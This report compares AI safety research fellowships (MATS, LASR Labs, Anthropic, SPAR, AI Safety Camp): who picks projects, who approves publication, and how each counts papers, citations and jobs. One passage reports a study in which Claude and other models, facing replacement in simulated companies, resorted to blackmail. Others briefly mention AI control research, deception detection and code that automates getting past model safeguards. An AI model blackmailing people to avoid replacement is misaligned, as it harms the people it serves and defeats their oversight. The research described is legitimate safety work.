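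Researchers at OpenAI can be more demanding when they mentor elsewhere. Tomek Korbak, who works there on monitoring AI agents, runs a MATS stream with Micah Carroll. According to MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll* page, an ideal project ends with a paper submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship. In June 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences and other organisations in calling for grant proposals, with up to $10 million available for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026), but the call doesn't offer placements with a mentor. Newcomers can work with its researchers through other programs, including MATS, where Neel Nanda mentors, and LASR, whose recent mentors include Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski. Those fellows follow the output rules of MATS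 or LASR.

### Who chooses the question and who approves publication?

Fellows at LASR and Anthropic mostly choose from questions that other people have proposed. LASR requires every project to address a concrete way that advanced AI could threaten human survival. It asks fellows which projects they prefer, but it makes the final assignments. In the 2023 round, every fellow got one of their top-rated projects.

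Anthropic's projects have to fit the company's research priorities. In 2024, it told applicants that mentors would lead the projects. It now says that mentors pitch ideas and that fellows "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". This may give fellows more influence, or it may just be friendlier wording, since the postings for the 2026 cohorts still described mentors as leading projects. OpenAI lists priority areas such as safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, but its announcement doesn't specify whether the fellow or the mentor picks the project.

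A list of prepared projects probably helps fellows publish, because an experienced mentor can rule out questions that would take a year, which a newcomer often can't do. But someone with an unusual question has no obvious way to pursue it, particularly at a company that wants work on its own priorities.

LASR, Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain in their calls and announcements who approves publication. At LASR the authors presumably decide, as they would at a university, although a mentor from a company or a government institute may need their employer's permission. Anthropic's fellows are not its employees, as the 2024 announcement made clear, and in mid-2025 an outside firm employed them. Their contracts may still give Anthropic the right to review papers. Even without that right, a mentor who is also a co-author could hold back a paper.

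Anthropic has allowed fellows to publish unflattering results about its models. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, Claude and some models from other companies resorted to blackmail. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't block every embarrassing result, but it can't show whether the company has blocked or delayed others.

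Approval matters most in security research, where publishing too early can do harm. Anthropic's fellows have built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws. Someone has to decide how much detail about such flaws to publish, and when, so a fellow could finish the research within four months and still have to wait for others to fix their software before publishing it in full.

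## What do the part-time programs SPAR and AI Safety Camp ask for?

SPAR requires mentees to write reports during the program, and it ends each round with an online Demo Day where they can present their work. AI Safety Camp requires each project lead to choose what the team will produce before recruiting its members. Most of its teams finish with a short online talk. Neither program requires a paper, and most of their teams have far fewer hours to write one than a LASR Labs team does.

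### SPAR's written reports

SPAR's Spring 2025 round, which ran from 10 February to 17 May, required a midterm report and a final report, and offered an optional poster session. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025) explains that the organisers wanted mentees and mentors to have "legible outputs" from their projects. It doesn't define the phrase, which presumably means work that someone outside the team can read and judge. A mentee whose experiment failed would at least have a document describing what they had tried.

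The organisers didn't mention a length, format or marking scheme for the reports, and they didn't tell teams to publish them. A report that only the mentor and the organisers read would apparently have been enough.

SPAR's most recent wording is vaguer. In *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR promises mentors that it keeps mentees progressing "by requiring regular written reports", but it no longer specifies how many. The purpose of the reports has also changed, from producing something lasting in 2025 to keeping the project moving in 2026. This may only be because the later wording is for mentors, who want to know that their mentees will do the work. But if SPAR has replaced the final report with a series of short updates, mentees will have less to show a future employer.

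The presentation may have become more important. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, also from Spring 2026, lists presenting at Demo Day as the third of four steps a mentee can expect, after choosing a project and doing the research. SPAR called the poster session optional in 2025, but here it doesn't say whether presenting is optional or mandatory.

Mentors can add their own requirements. In 2025, SPAR told mentors that they would define the requirements for taking part, and suggested project types that included reviews of risk assessment techniques, replications of published papers, a system for filtering a language model's outputs, and an interface for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). A good replication or a working interface can be useful to other researchers even if it never becomes a paper.

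SPAR still uses papers to attract applicants, as it did in 2025. Its Spring 2026 site says in one place that most projects result in papers, and in another that most lead to "published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors". The second claim is easier to meet because it includes preprints. Neither claim appears in the steps SPAR sets out for mentees, which mention publications only in the fourth, when many mentors and mentees continue working together after the program. The claim is therefore best read as describing what often happens eventually, not something due by the end of the three months.

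Some of the papers may also have started before the program. In its invitation to the May 2025 Demo Day, SPAR (2025) said that projects from that round had already been accepted at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. But ICML's deadline is usually in late January, before the round began, and NeurIPS was still taking submissions on Demo Day. A team that started in February couldn't have had a paper accepted at either main conference. SPAR may have been counting workshops, or may have edited the page later. Some projects may also have been under way already, since SPAR told mentees that an existing team could use the program to find new members.

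### Demo Day

Demo Day combines an online conference with a job fair. SPAR held the event on 13 December 2025 on Gather.town, a site where visitors move around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby. It opened at 8am Pacific time. Teams presented posters from 9:00 to 10:30, then gave lightning talks (very short presentations) for an hour. At 11:30, the career fair opened to SPAR participants only for half an hour, while small groups discussed AI safety. The fair opened to the public at noon, and the organisers announced the prizes at 1pm.

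The May 2025 event had the same parts in the same order, with an hour for posters, an hour for talks and 90 minutes for the fair. SPAR listed eight organisations at the fair, including METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS. Prizes totalled $7,000. The best poster and the best lightning talk won $2,000 each, and the second- and third-place posters and the runner-up talk won $1,000 each.

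A mentee could therefore present a poster and, an hour or two later, talk to an organisation that might hire them or offer them a full-time fellowship, so it's worth having something presentable by Demo Day even if the research isn't finished. However, the posters probably don't get much scrutiny. December's event had more than 90 projects, so a visitor who wanted to see them all in the 90-minute session would have had less than a minute for each. An hour is only long enough for twelve five-minute talks, so unless several ran at once, most teams could present only a poster.

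| Round | Number of projects | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 43 | Projects named in the invitation to the May Demo Day |
| Fall 2025 | More than 90 | Projects at the December Demo Day |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | Projects open to applicants |

These figures aren't fully comparable, and SPAR's own counts vary. In a forum announcement of the May event, SPAR (2025) reported more than 45 projects and over 160 researchers. Kairos counted 80 projects in the Fall 2025 round, fewer than SPAR reported for its Demo Day. The SPAR list for Spring 2026 probably overstates how many projects went ahead, because mentors could reject every applicant and cancel their projects. Still, the program roughly doubled in size between the spring and fall of 2025. In January 2026, Kairos said the next round would probably not be until the fall.

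### AI Safety Camp's proposals

AI Safety Camp asks about outputs months before the research starts. Anyone who wants to lead a project writes a proposal using a template with an "Output" section, where the organisers ask what the team will have produced by the end of the project. They suggest a blog post, an academic paper, a code repository or a web tool, but allow other outputs. They also ask how the lead will share the outcome with the world.

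The template also helps the lead be realistic about the output. The lead can describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project, the first step, what might go wrong and what the team would do instead. Another section covers whether the project could make the world worse, for example by spreading dangerous information or helping make AI systems more powerful. The template is similar to the MATS research plan, which includes a theory of change and a fallback, but MATS fellows write their plans after several weeks of research, while the camp's leads write theirs before they have a team.

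The organisers tell leads to write their proposals for potential applicants, and they post the final versions publicly before team members apply. For the edition that starts in January 2027, applications run from 13 to 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack. Applicants can choose a project by what it aims to produce, such as a paper or videos. The lead of a video project in the 2026 edition listed the jobs involved, including choosing topics, writing scripts, recording and answering comments, according to the AI Safety Camp site.

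The disadvantage is that the lead has to choose an output before knowing who will join or what the research will find. Before the closing presentations in 2024, AI Safety Camp warned the audience that some projects had changed since their proposals and that a few had been cancelled. A 2025 project was titled "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", but AI Safety Camp (2025) lists its output as a survey of representation engineering, which means finding and editing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Another team set out to use interpretability for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. It decided that control research needed too much experimental infrastructure to be a starting point, so it first tested a simple method of detecting deception.

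AI Safety Camp seems to treat the proposed output as a plan that the team can revise, but it is stricter about time. Members must promise at least ten hours a week and may join only one team. The camp introduced the one-team limit because people who joined two usually ran out of time and dropped one. SPAR doesn't limit the number of projects, but it said in 2025 that it would contact anyone whose commitments exceeded 30 hours a week.

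### The closing talks

AI Safety Camp teams usually present their findings at an online event at the end of the program. The 2024 event took place on Zoom over the weekend of 27 and 28 April, and anyone could attend. Each team had ten minutes. The organisers divided the talks into five blocks of five or six, and after each block the audience could question the speakers in breakout rooms. The organisers put recordings of the talks online with summaries of the projects. The 2024 camp had 159 participants and only two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

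In 2025 the teams gave lightning talks at an online event called MAISU. This format suits a camp with two staff and projects that range from mathematics to street campaigning. The organisers couldn't grade all of that work by one standard, but almost any team can explain what it did in a few minutes. The talks were recorded, so even a team that never writes anything up leaves a public account of its work.

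### What the 2025 teams produced

Several months after its 10th edition ended in April 2025, AI Safety Camp published a list of the outputs from the edition's 27 projects. The table below shows each project once, in the highest row that fits its listed outputs, so a team with a paper and some code is under papers. The closing talk doesn't count as a separate output, because 25 of the 27 teams have one. The camp listed no outputs for one campaign, so its placement is based on the team's summary.

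| Output | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | The survey of representation engineering |
| Post, report or other document | 8 | A series of LessWrong posts on ways of understanding language models |
| Tool, code or website | 6 | Code that automates attempts to get past a model's safeguards |
| Campaign or course | 2 | Leafleting and short videos in San Francisco |
| Only a talk, slides or a poster | 4 | Experiments comparing brain activity with a language model |
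| Unclear | 3 | Links that don't reveal what kind of output they lead to |

Of the 27 projects, 4 (15%) had a paper. The documents in the second row vary a lot, and the camp describes one only as a "work-out" and another as an "output document". Counting each project in every row it fits would raise the number with a tool, code or website from six to ten.

The count of four papers is probably too low. The team that tested a way of detecting deception submitted to a workshop in mid-February, about six weeks after starting, but the camp lists only a progress update for it. Another team's summary includes what looks like a paper's abstract, although its listed outputs are code and a LessWrong post. Including both would bring the count to 6 out of 27, or 22%.

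The four listed papers needed different amounts of new research. For one, a team of five devised a measure of how consistently a language model changes its beliefs when it sees new evidence. They tested models from five families and found that larger, more capable ones were more consistent. For another, a team of four found that GPT-2, an older language model, relies heavily on punctuation to process text, while one of the newer models they tested doesn't. They submitted that paper to AAAI, a large AI conference that usually takes submissions in the summer, so they probably finished it after the camp.

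The survey mostly required reading and organising other people's work. The fourth paper came from a team led by Abram Demski, who gave weekly lectures on his own research agenda. The other four members helped him revise the paper, which was about that approach, and two became co-authors. Such work seems a sensible use of ten hours a week, but it means only two of the four papers clearly came from the teams' own experiments.

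Some teams with interesting results have very little in writing. One team of five worked on soft optimization, the topic of Jeremy Gillen's team in 2023. They compared a standard method with versions of quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better options that a trusted policy might choose, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Quantilization did better in both settings they tried, but the only output listed is the lightning talk. Without code or a write-up, another researcher would struggle to check or build on that result, which is the problem SPAR's final report was supposed to prevent.

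In other cases, a team's work can't be judged by whether it produced a document. The two people who ran the San Francisco campaign, which wasn't meant to produce a report, handed out flyers several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people. Another team, which was trying to automate safety research, wrote a small template for The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for running machine learning experiments. The template is now part of Sakana's official code, an unusually clear sign of outside approval.

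### How much can a part-time team do?

SPAR projects had about four mentees each in Fall 2025. Four people who each work 10 hours a week for 12 weeks work 480 hours in total, the same as one MATS fellow in a twelve-week program. A SPAR team can have half or twice that much time, depending on its mentees.

| Team | Hours per person per week | Total over 12 weeks | Full-time weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
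| Four SPAR mentees, minimum | 5 | 240 | 6 |
| Four AI Safety Camp members | 10 | 480 | 12 |
| One MATS fellow | 40 | 480 | 12 |
| Four SPAR mentees, maximum | 20 | 960 | 24 |
| Four LASR Labs fellows | 40 | 1,920 | 48 |

SPAR projects vary even more than this suggests, because teams vary in size. In its 2025 guidance, SPAR told mentors that a project could receive between 5 and 100 hours of work a week in total, or 60 to 1,200 hours over 12 weeks. Of the 43 projects at the May 2025 Demo Day, six had a single mentee and one had 24. SPAR could not reasonably expect the same output from all of them, which may be why it requires reports and leaves the rest to mentors.

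A part-time team also gets less done in a combined 480 hours than one full-time fellow does in 480 hours. SPAR expects mentees to meet as a team every week and with their mentor every week or two. If each meeting lasts an hour, someone working five hours a week could spend 30 to 40% of their time in meetings. Everyone on the team has to learn the background, and people who return to a problem once or twice a week will forget some of the details in between. One advantage of part-time work is that experiments can run, and people can think about the results, on days when nobody is officially working.

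Adding people doesn't solve the problem. The largest team in the 2025 camp had 23 members, who studied how AI models work out the equations behind a series of numbers. If they all worked the ten hours a week they promised, they had 2,760 hours over 12 weeks, well above the 1,920 of a LASR Labs team. They produced two tools for exploring the models and an interim report, in which they called their results preliminary and said they planned to keep working to confirm them. Some members probably worked much less than ten hours a week, and coordinating 23 volunteers must have taken a lot of the remaining time.

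With 480 hours, a reasonable goal is a clear answer to one small question, written up as a forum post with the code attached. A replication, a literature review or a simple tool is also realistic. A workshop paper is possible if the lead arrives with a well-defined experiment, as the deception team's February submission suggests. A main conference paper would usually need a larger time commitment, a project already under way, or several months of work after the program.

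SPAR asks mentors to propose projects that a team can complete in three months, with each mentee working 5 to 20 hours a week. It also offers grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute. The grants let a team run larger experiments, but the team still needs time to analyse them and write up the results.

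## Which outputs do the programs count when they report their impact?

The programs have no common measure of success. MATS counts papers and citations, LASR Labs lists conference acceptances, Anthropic gives the share of its fellows who have published, and AI Safety Camp's organisers paid an outside group to estimate how many new researchers the camp creates. A piece of work can therefore count at one program and not at another. Even within MATS, a LessWrong post was enough to make someone a published alumnus in the 2024 survey but probably doesn't count toward the totals the program advertises now.

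### Forum posts in MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Among the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%. Others had conference or journal papers. MATS counted all of these as publications, so the 68% includes fellows with one forum post as well as fellows with a NeurIPS paper.

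MATS also asked respondents whether their publication would have happened without the program, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said the quality was "much higher" because of MATS.

The 78% figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines two quite different answers. Almost any publication "possibly" would not have happened if its author had spent the year elsewhere. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without MATS, and alumni who feel grateful to the program may be more likely to fill in its survey. But MATS was right to ask the question, because a paper that a fellow would have written anyway raises the program's count without adding to the field's output.

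An evaluation specialist who audited 17 programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* noted that 30% of the alumni in the survey said they would have attended MATS without any stipend. People this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research, so MATS may partly be measuring how well it selects fellows rather than how much it helps them.

### Papers and citations in MATS's later totals

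MATS now advertises cumulative totals. It gave one set to applicants for Summer 2026, another in a June mailing-list announcement (MATS, 2026), and a third in its Winter 2027 call. In late November, its website still showed the third set and added an h-index for the whole organisation.

| Announcement | People | Papers or publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 call (deadline 18 January 2026) | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
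| 3 June 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | Not given |
| Winter 2027 call (deadline 6 September 2026) and website | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

The h-index combines the number of papers with how often they are cited. It is the largest number h for which at least h papers have at least h citations each. For example, a program with five papers that have 50, 12, 4, 3 and 1 citations would have an h-index of 3, because at least three papers have three or more citations but only three have four or more. MATS's h-index of 59 means that at least 59 of its fellows' papers, more than a quarter of the 215, have 59 or more citations each.

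One advantage of the h-index is that a single famous paper can't raise it by more than one. However, it goes up with age even if nobody does any more work. If the small program publishes nothing for a year and its papers reach 80, 20, 9, 6 and 5 citations, its h-index rises from 3 to 5. It also goes up with size. If two programs each have three papers with six citations each, each program has an h-index of 3. If they merged, the new program would have six such papers and an h-index of 6, although the research would be the same.

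MATS's figures show both effects. Between the first and third rows of the table, the number of publications grew by about 43% and the number of people by 41%. Both rows have roughly one publication for every three people, so the larger total mostly reflects a larger program.

Citations grew much faster, by about 130%, probably mainly because the papers had been out longer. From June to the Winter 2027 call, the total rose by about 4,700 citations, while MATS added only about 15 publications. To explain the increase, those 15 would have needed more than 300 citations each within about three months. Most of the new citations must therefore belong to older papers, either because researchers kept citing them or because MATS added some that it had previously missed.

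MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's data from May 2026, breaks citations down by the last cohort each fellow attended. Fellows who finished with the Winter 2023–24 cohort had an average of 41.7 citations, against 2.2 for those from Winter 2026. The later fellows have had less time to accumulate citations, so the gap doesn't show that their work is worse. According to the analysis, the same problem affects publication rates by cohort.

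MATS's totals measure research that its fellows contributed to, which is more than the research they did themselves. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of why AI assistants tell users what they want to hear, is on MATS's public list of fellows' research. The paper has 19 authors, one of whom MATS identifies as a fellow. MATS doesn't explain how it credits shared work, but if it adds up citations in the usual way, every citation of that paper counts in full. University departments normally count citations this way too, and a fellow may have done much of the work on a paper with many authors.

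Forum posts probably don't enter these totals. Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, linked an earlier figure of 7,800 citations to a Google Scholar profile and described the outputs as papers. On its website, MATS uses the broader phrase "research publications". The public list there includes at least one essay, on how to distribute wealth once AI does most of the work, but almost everything else is a paper. MATS hasn't published a definition, so the count could include a few posts, particularly if Google Scholar indexes them.

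Excluding posts removes the most common type of publication in the 2024 survey from the headline figures. It also makes an interpretability fellow with three short papers look more productive than a fellow who spent the same time on a careful series of posts about how AI companies should test their models. This comparison is unfair because papers aren't reliably better than posts, and a preprint gets little more outside review.

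MATS also reports mentors' assessments of fellows and participants' satisfaction. In its Winter 2023–24 review, mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation. These figures reflect mentors' opinions of fellows' abilities rather than fellows' actual output. Participants in the program before the Summer 2026 call rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10, which leaves very little room for a better program to score higher.

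### Acceptances at LASR Labs and SPAR

LASR Labs reports its best results and doesn't give a total number of papers or citations. In its Winter 2027 call, it lists three papers at the NeurIPS 2025 main conference, one of them an oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. It also mentions papers at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshop papers at all three conferences or main conference papers at the first two.

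Acceptances have a clear advantage over paper counts because reviewers outside the program have to approve the work. They are also easier to interpret than citations, which can take years to accumulate. But LASR's list of highlights doesn't show how often its teams succeed, because LASR doesn't report how many papers they submitted or how many the conferences rejected. Three main conference papers would be an excellent result from four submissions but a more ordinary one from fifteen.

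The NeurIPS results also come from an earlier version of the program. The oral presentation appears to have been for the paper on feature absorption, which a team started in July 2024. Someone who joins LASR in January 2027 because of that team's success will have different mentors and probably much better AI tools than the team had.

SPAR also advertises highlights, such as conference acceptances and job offers, which cover only the projects that went well. It doesn't appear to publish how many mentees complete the written reports it requires, a figure that would cover every project.

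### Published fellows and new employees at Anthropic

Anthropic counts people instead of papers, and reports that over 65% of its fellows have published. This rate is more informative than a bare total because it accounts for the fellows who haven't published. Four fellows who write one paper together count four times, though, so readers can work out that at least 130 of 200 fellows have published but not how many papers they produced.

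Anthropic doesn't define "published work" either. Its examples include research papers and the model-testing tool Petri, so it apparently counts useful software, which a count of conference acceptances would miss. It isn't clear whether a blog post alone would be enough.

Adding the programs' figures together could count some outputs more than once. Kai Fronsdal presented Petri at the MATS symposium in August 2025, so both programs can reasonably claim it. In 2024, participants from AI Safety Camp, SPAR and another program called MARS wrote a set of literature reviews together on whether AI could automate alignment research, and each program could list them as its own output.

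Anthropic's other measure is hiring. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and Anthropic says it has helped many more to work on safety elsewhere. Hiring is a practical test of the program for a company, but it isn't a neutral measure of fellows' quality, since Anthropic both runs the fellowship and makes the job offers, and can hire more fellows whenever it has more vacancies.

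### Jobs

Nearly every program reports jobs, which fits their main purpose of moving people into AI safety careers, but their figures measure different things. LASR says that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", which could include people who have since left the field. MATS says that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in the field now. Earlier in 2026, it gave 80% for those who graduated before 2025, a smaller group that had more time to find work.

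The reported impact also depends on what a program counts as "work". In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing alignment research independently, perhaps on a grant. Independent research is real work, and some of the people doing it are very good, but it is a different result from being hired by a lab.

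In that survey, MATS reported what share of respondents were working to make AI more powerful, an outcome it presumably doesn't want. It first gave the figure as 7%, then corrected it to 1.4% after finding that it had included people from a later program and some late replies. Including the two eligible late replies would make it about 4%. The numbers are tiny, but few programs report any such figure.

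How do fellows think a program helps them get jobs? In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS heard from 123 alumni, and an analysis of 106 of them lists the benefits they named:

| Benefit of MATS | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

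Skill was the most common single answer among alumni. The analysis concludes that they named it less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the CV, the connections and the reference are added together. Publications can explain only part of the benefit, because a mentor's reference or a useful introduction may get someone a job before they have published anything.

A job is also weak evidence that a program has added to the amount of safety research. As the audit argues, a program does that only if the fellow would not have reached the field otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good for the role. Someone from MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it accepts the strongest applicants even though some would have succeeded anyway. That goal is sensible if time is short, but progress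 toward it should be measured by how much sooner people start, which the 75% doesn't include.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

Of the five programs, AI Safety Camp has the most detailed public assessment, although it isn't fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, a research consultancy. An organiser said the camp had asked Arb to stay neutral and that the lead evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. But Holton's co-author and one of Arb's co-founders had both taken part in early editions, and the assessment names the co-founder as a typical researcher the camp had produced. The organiser accepted that readers should be somewhat sceptical of the report.

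Arb treated new researchers as the main result and publications as a secondary one. It reasoned that a field's productivity depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how good they are and how well they are matched to projects. A camp lasting a few months can't do much about the last three, which all have limits, whereas the number of researchers can keep growing. Arb assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm.

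Arb used a survey of people from every edition, which got only 24 replies, about 10% of participants. Because enthusiastic and unhappy people are more likely to answer surveys, it also looked up the careers of all 101 participants it studied from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions.

Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project and anything that followed from it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the participants who didn't respond, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

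It turned this into a cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets.

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of AI safety training and $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. It tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project.

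The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that 5–10% of participants become researchers. At 1.6%, the cost per researcher would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. The cost estimate also leaves out the unpaid time of skilled participants. If 100 people each work 140 hours, the camp uses 14,000 hours to produce five to ten researchers, or 1,400 to 2,800 hours per researcher. Many of the others presumably learn something useful, so the hours don't benefit only those few.

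Even this assessment relies on publications more than it first appears to, because Arb identified new researchers by checking whether participants had published. Someone who left the camp for a policy or engineering job and never wrote a paper would not count. Arb also acknowledged that it couldn't assess the quality of the research. It called the number of publications a flawed metric, but thought that judging the work itself would be too difficult.

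Arb's secondary measures included papers, grants and jobs. It found that 67 of the 101 participants had written something on AI or AI safety, including LessWrong posts, and that 48 had a publication. Counting only publications therefore leaves out 19 people. Follow-on projects had raised about $600,000 in outside grants. Of the 20 people who answered a question about job and grant applications, 14 had mentioned their camp project, and two of them thought it had been crucial.

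Some of the camp's value wouldn't appear under any of these headings. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher interviewed participants and mentors from an earlier edition. The researcher had expected research to be about 25% of the camp's value, but after the interviews estimated 15%, with 35% from people testing whether the work suited them and 30% from showing others what they could do. These are one person's impressions. Some participants discovered that alignment research wasn't for them, which can save someone years but looks like a failure in a count of researchers or papers.

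### Was one camp post worth the time?

When the camp's organisers appealed for funding, an argument began online about what the camp should count. One critic found that only two of the papers listed in the appeal were from 2022 or later, one in what the critic called a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic asked whether the camp was still producing good work now that newcomers could go to programs like MATS.

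An organiser replied that the camp had never tried to get papers into selective conferences. It exists to let people on the edge of the field learn by doing, and some papers "came out anyway". The organiser pointed to about 50 outputs from past editions, most of them forum posts, and said much of the most valued AI safety research had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. The critic answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clear and above some minimum standard.

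Both have a point, but there were too few papers to settle much. An alumnus who had donated to the camp noted that the list contained only eight papers from all the editions since 2018, so two recent ones didn't show a clear decline. Papers can also take a long time to appear. A team at the first camp, in early 2018, began one that NeurIPS selected for a spotlight presentation in 2021, so a count made in 2019 would not have included it.

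The critic then compared a post by the 2023 team that studied soft optimization under Jeremy Gillen with the work that went into it. The critic had spent 9 person-weeks on a post about a related subject and considered it not quite good enough to publish as a paper. The team's post seemed slightly worse to the critic, who estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks: four people working half-time for 12 weeks, plus some of Gillen's time.

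One team member thought the true figure was 12 to 15 person-weeks. This member had worked about ten hours a week, and the team had been beginners who spent much of that time learning the subject. The lower estimate is more believable, since the camp normally asks for ten hours a week. At that rate, four people would work the equivalent of 12 full-time weeks over a 12-week period, and six people would work 18.

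On the team member's figures, the post took about one and a half times as long as the critic's, rather than nearly three times. That is a respectable result for part-time beginners, but it is still an inefficient way to produce forum posts. Whether it was worth it depends on how much the team learned and what its members did next, which neither side had counted.

### What the figures leave out

The table compares the measures each program reports in the claims described above. "No" means the measure is absent from those claims, though the program may still collect it privately.

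| Program | Posts | Papers | Citations | Acceptances | Jobs | Mentor ratings | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | In the 2024 survey, but probably not in later totals | Total | Total and h-index | Alumni surveys | Share working in the field | Yes | Yes |
| LASR Labs | No | No total | No | Selected highlights | Share who went into the field | No | No |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Share of fellows with published work | No | No | Share hired by Anthropic | No | No |
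| SPAR | No | "Most projects" | No | Selected highlights | Some job offers | No | No |
| AI Safety Camp | Yes | Yes | No | Individual papers | Yes, through Arb | No | Yes, through Arb |

None of these claims includes the number of abandoned projects. AI Safety Camp comes closest, since it has mentioned a few cancelled projects and lists some teams whose only output was a talk. The programs also don't report the number of papers that conferences rejected. Without those numbers, an applicant can't tell whether a program's successes are typical.

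The totals also don't fall when research turns out to be wrong. After a LASR team released its 61 altered AI models, other researchers found that some could no longer hold an ordinary conversation. A paper that reports a problem like this cites the original work, which raises the team's citation count.

The most serious omission is a comparison group. According to the audit, none of the 17 programs has published results for similar people who didn't attend, although they reject most applicants and could follow up with those who narrowly missed a place. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS says Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has investigated the MATS program's impact in detail without publishing the results, so funders may know more than applicants do.

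## How many fellows publish, and can the programs' figures be compared?

At MATS and Anthropic, roughly 60–80% of fellows seem to publish something within a year or two of finishing. The figures don't show which program's fellows publish most, because the programs differ in which fellows they include, how long they wait before counting, and what they accept as a publication.

| Group | Date of count | What counts | Rate |
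|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "previous cohorts" | By January 2026 | Producing a paper | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, more than 200 fellows since early 2025 | By October 2026 | Publishing work from the fellowship | Over 65% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | A paper, post or codebase | About 75% |
| MATS, 106 alumni who answered a survey | Third quarter of 2025 | Any publication since MATS, by their own account | 64% |
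| MATS, main program only, Winter 2023–24 to Summer 2025 | May 2026 | At least one publication on record | 59% |
| MATS, main program plus extension, same cohorts | May 2026 | At least one publication on record | 75% |
| MATS, Winter 2026 | May 2026 | At least one publication on record | 14% |
| LASR Labs, Summer 2024 | By the Winter 2026 round | Acceptance at a NeurIPS workshop | 5 of 5 papers |
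| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | Early 2026 | Acceptance at NeurIPS | 50% of papers |

### Why did Anthropic's figure fall?

When it recruited for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic told applicants that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work, without explaining the difference.

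The two figures cover different people. By July 2026, the University of Chicago listing attributed the 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts" rather than to all previous cohorts. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a trade press article from June 2026, identifies it as the first cohort, for which Anthropic had planned 10 to 15 places. If that is right, "over 80%" could mean as few as 9 people out of 10, or 13 out of 15, which is too small a group to reliably predict what 200 fellows would do.

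The definition also changed. The old one counted fellows who "produce" a paper, whether or not they publish it, while the new one counts "published work", which can include a software tool. If 16 fellows in a cohort of 20 write a paper, 13 of them post theirs online, and one of the other four releases a tool, the rate is 80% under the old definition and 70% under the new one.

Some of the fellows counted in the newer figure had also had very little time to publish. Applications for the January cohort closed on 18 October, when fellows who had started in July were probably still in their four-month program. For example, if 80% of 140 earlier fellows had published but only 30% of 60 recent ones had, the overall rate would be 65% (112 + 18 = 130 of 200). The earlier fellows in this example publish as often as before, and the recent ones may well catch up.

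The share of fellows who publish may also have actually fallen. Anthropic cut the program from six months to four, admitted many more people and stopped aiming for a first-authored paper from each fellow, and any of these changes could have lowered the share. All of these explanations may be partly right, and the published figures can't separate them. The time papers take to appear probably accounts for a good part of the difference, because a program that grows this fast always has many recent fellows. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting what share of each cohort had published one year after the cohort ended.

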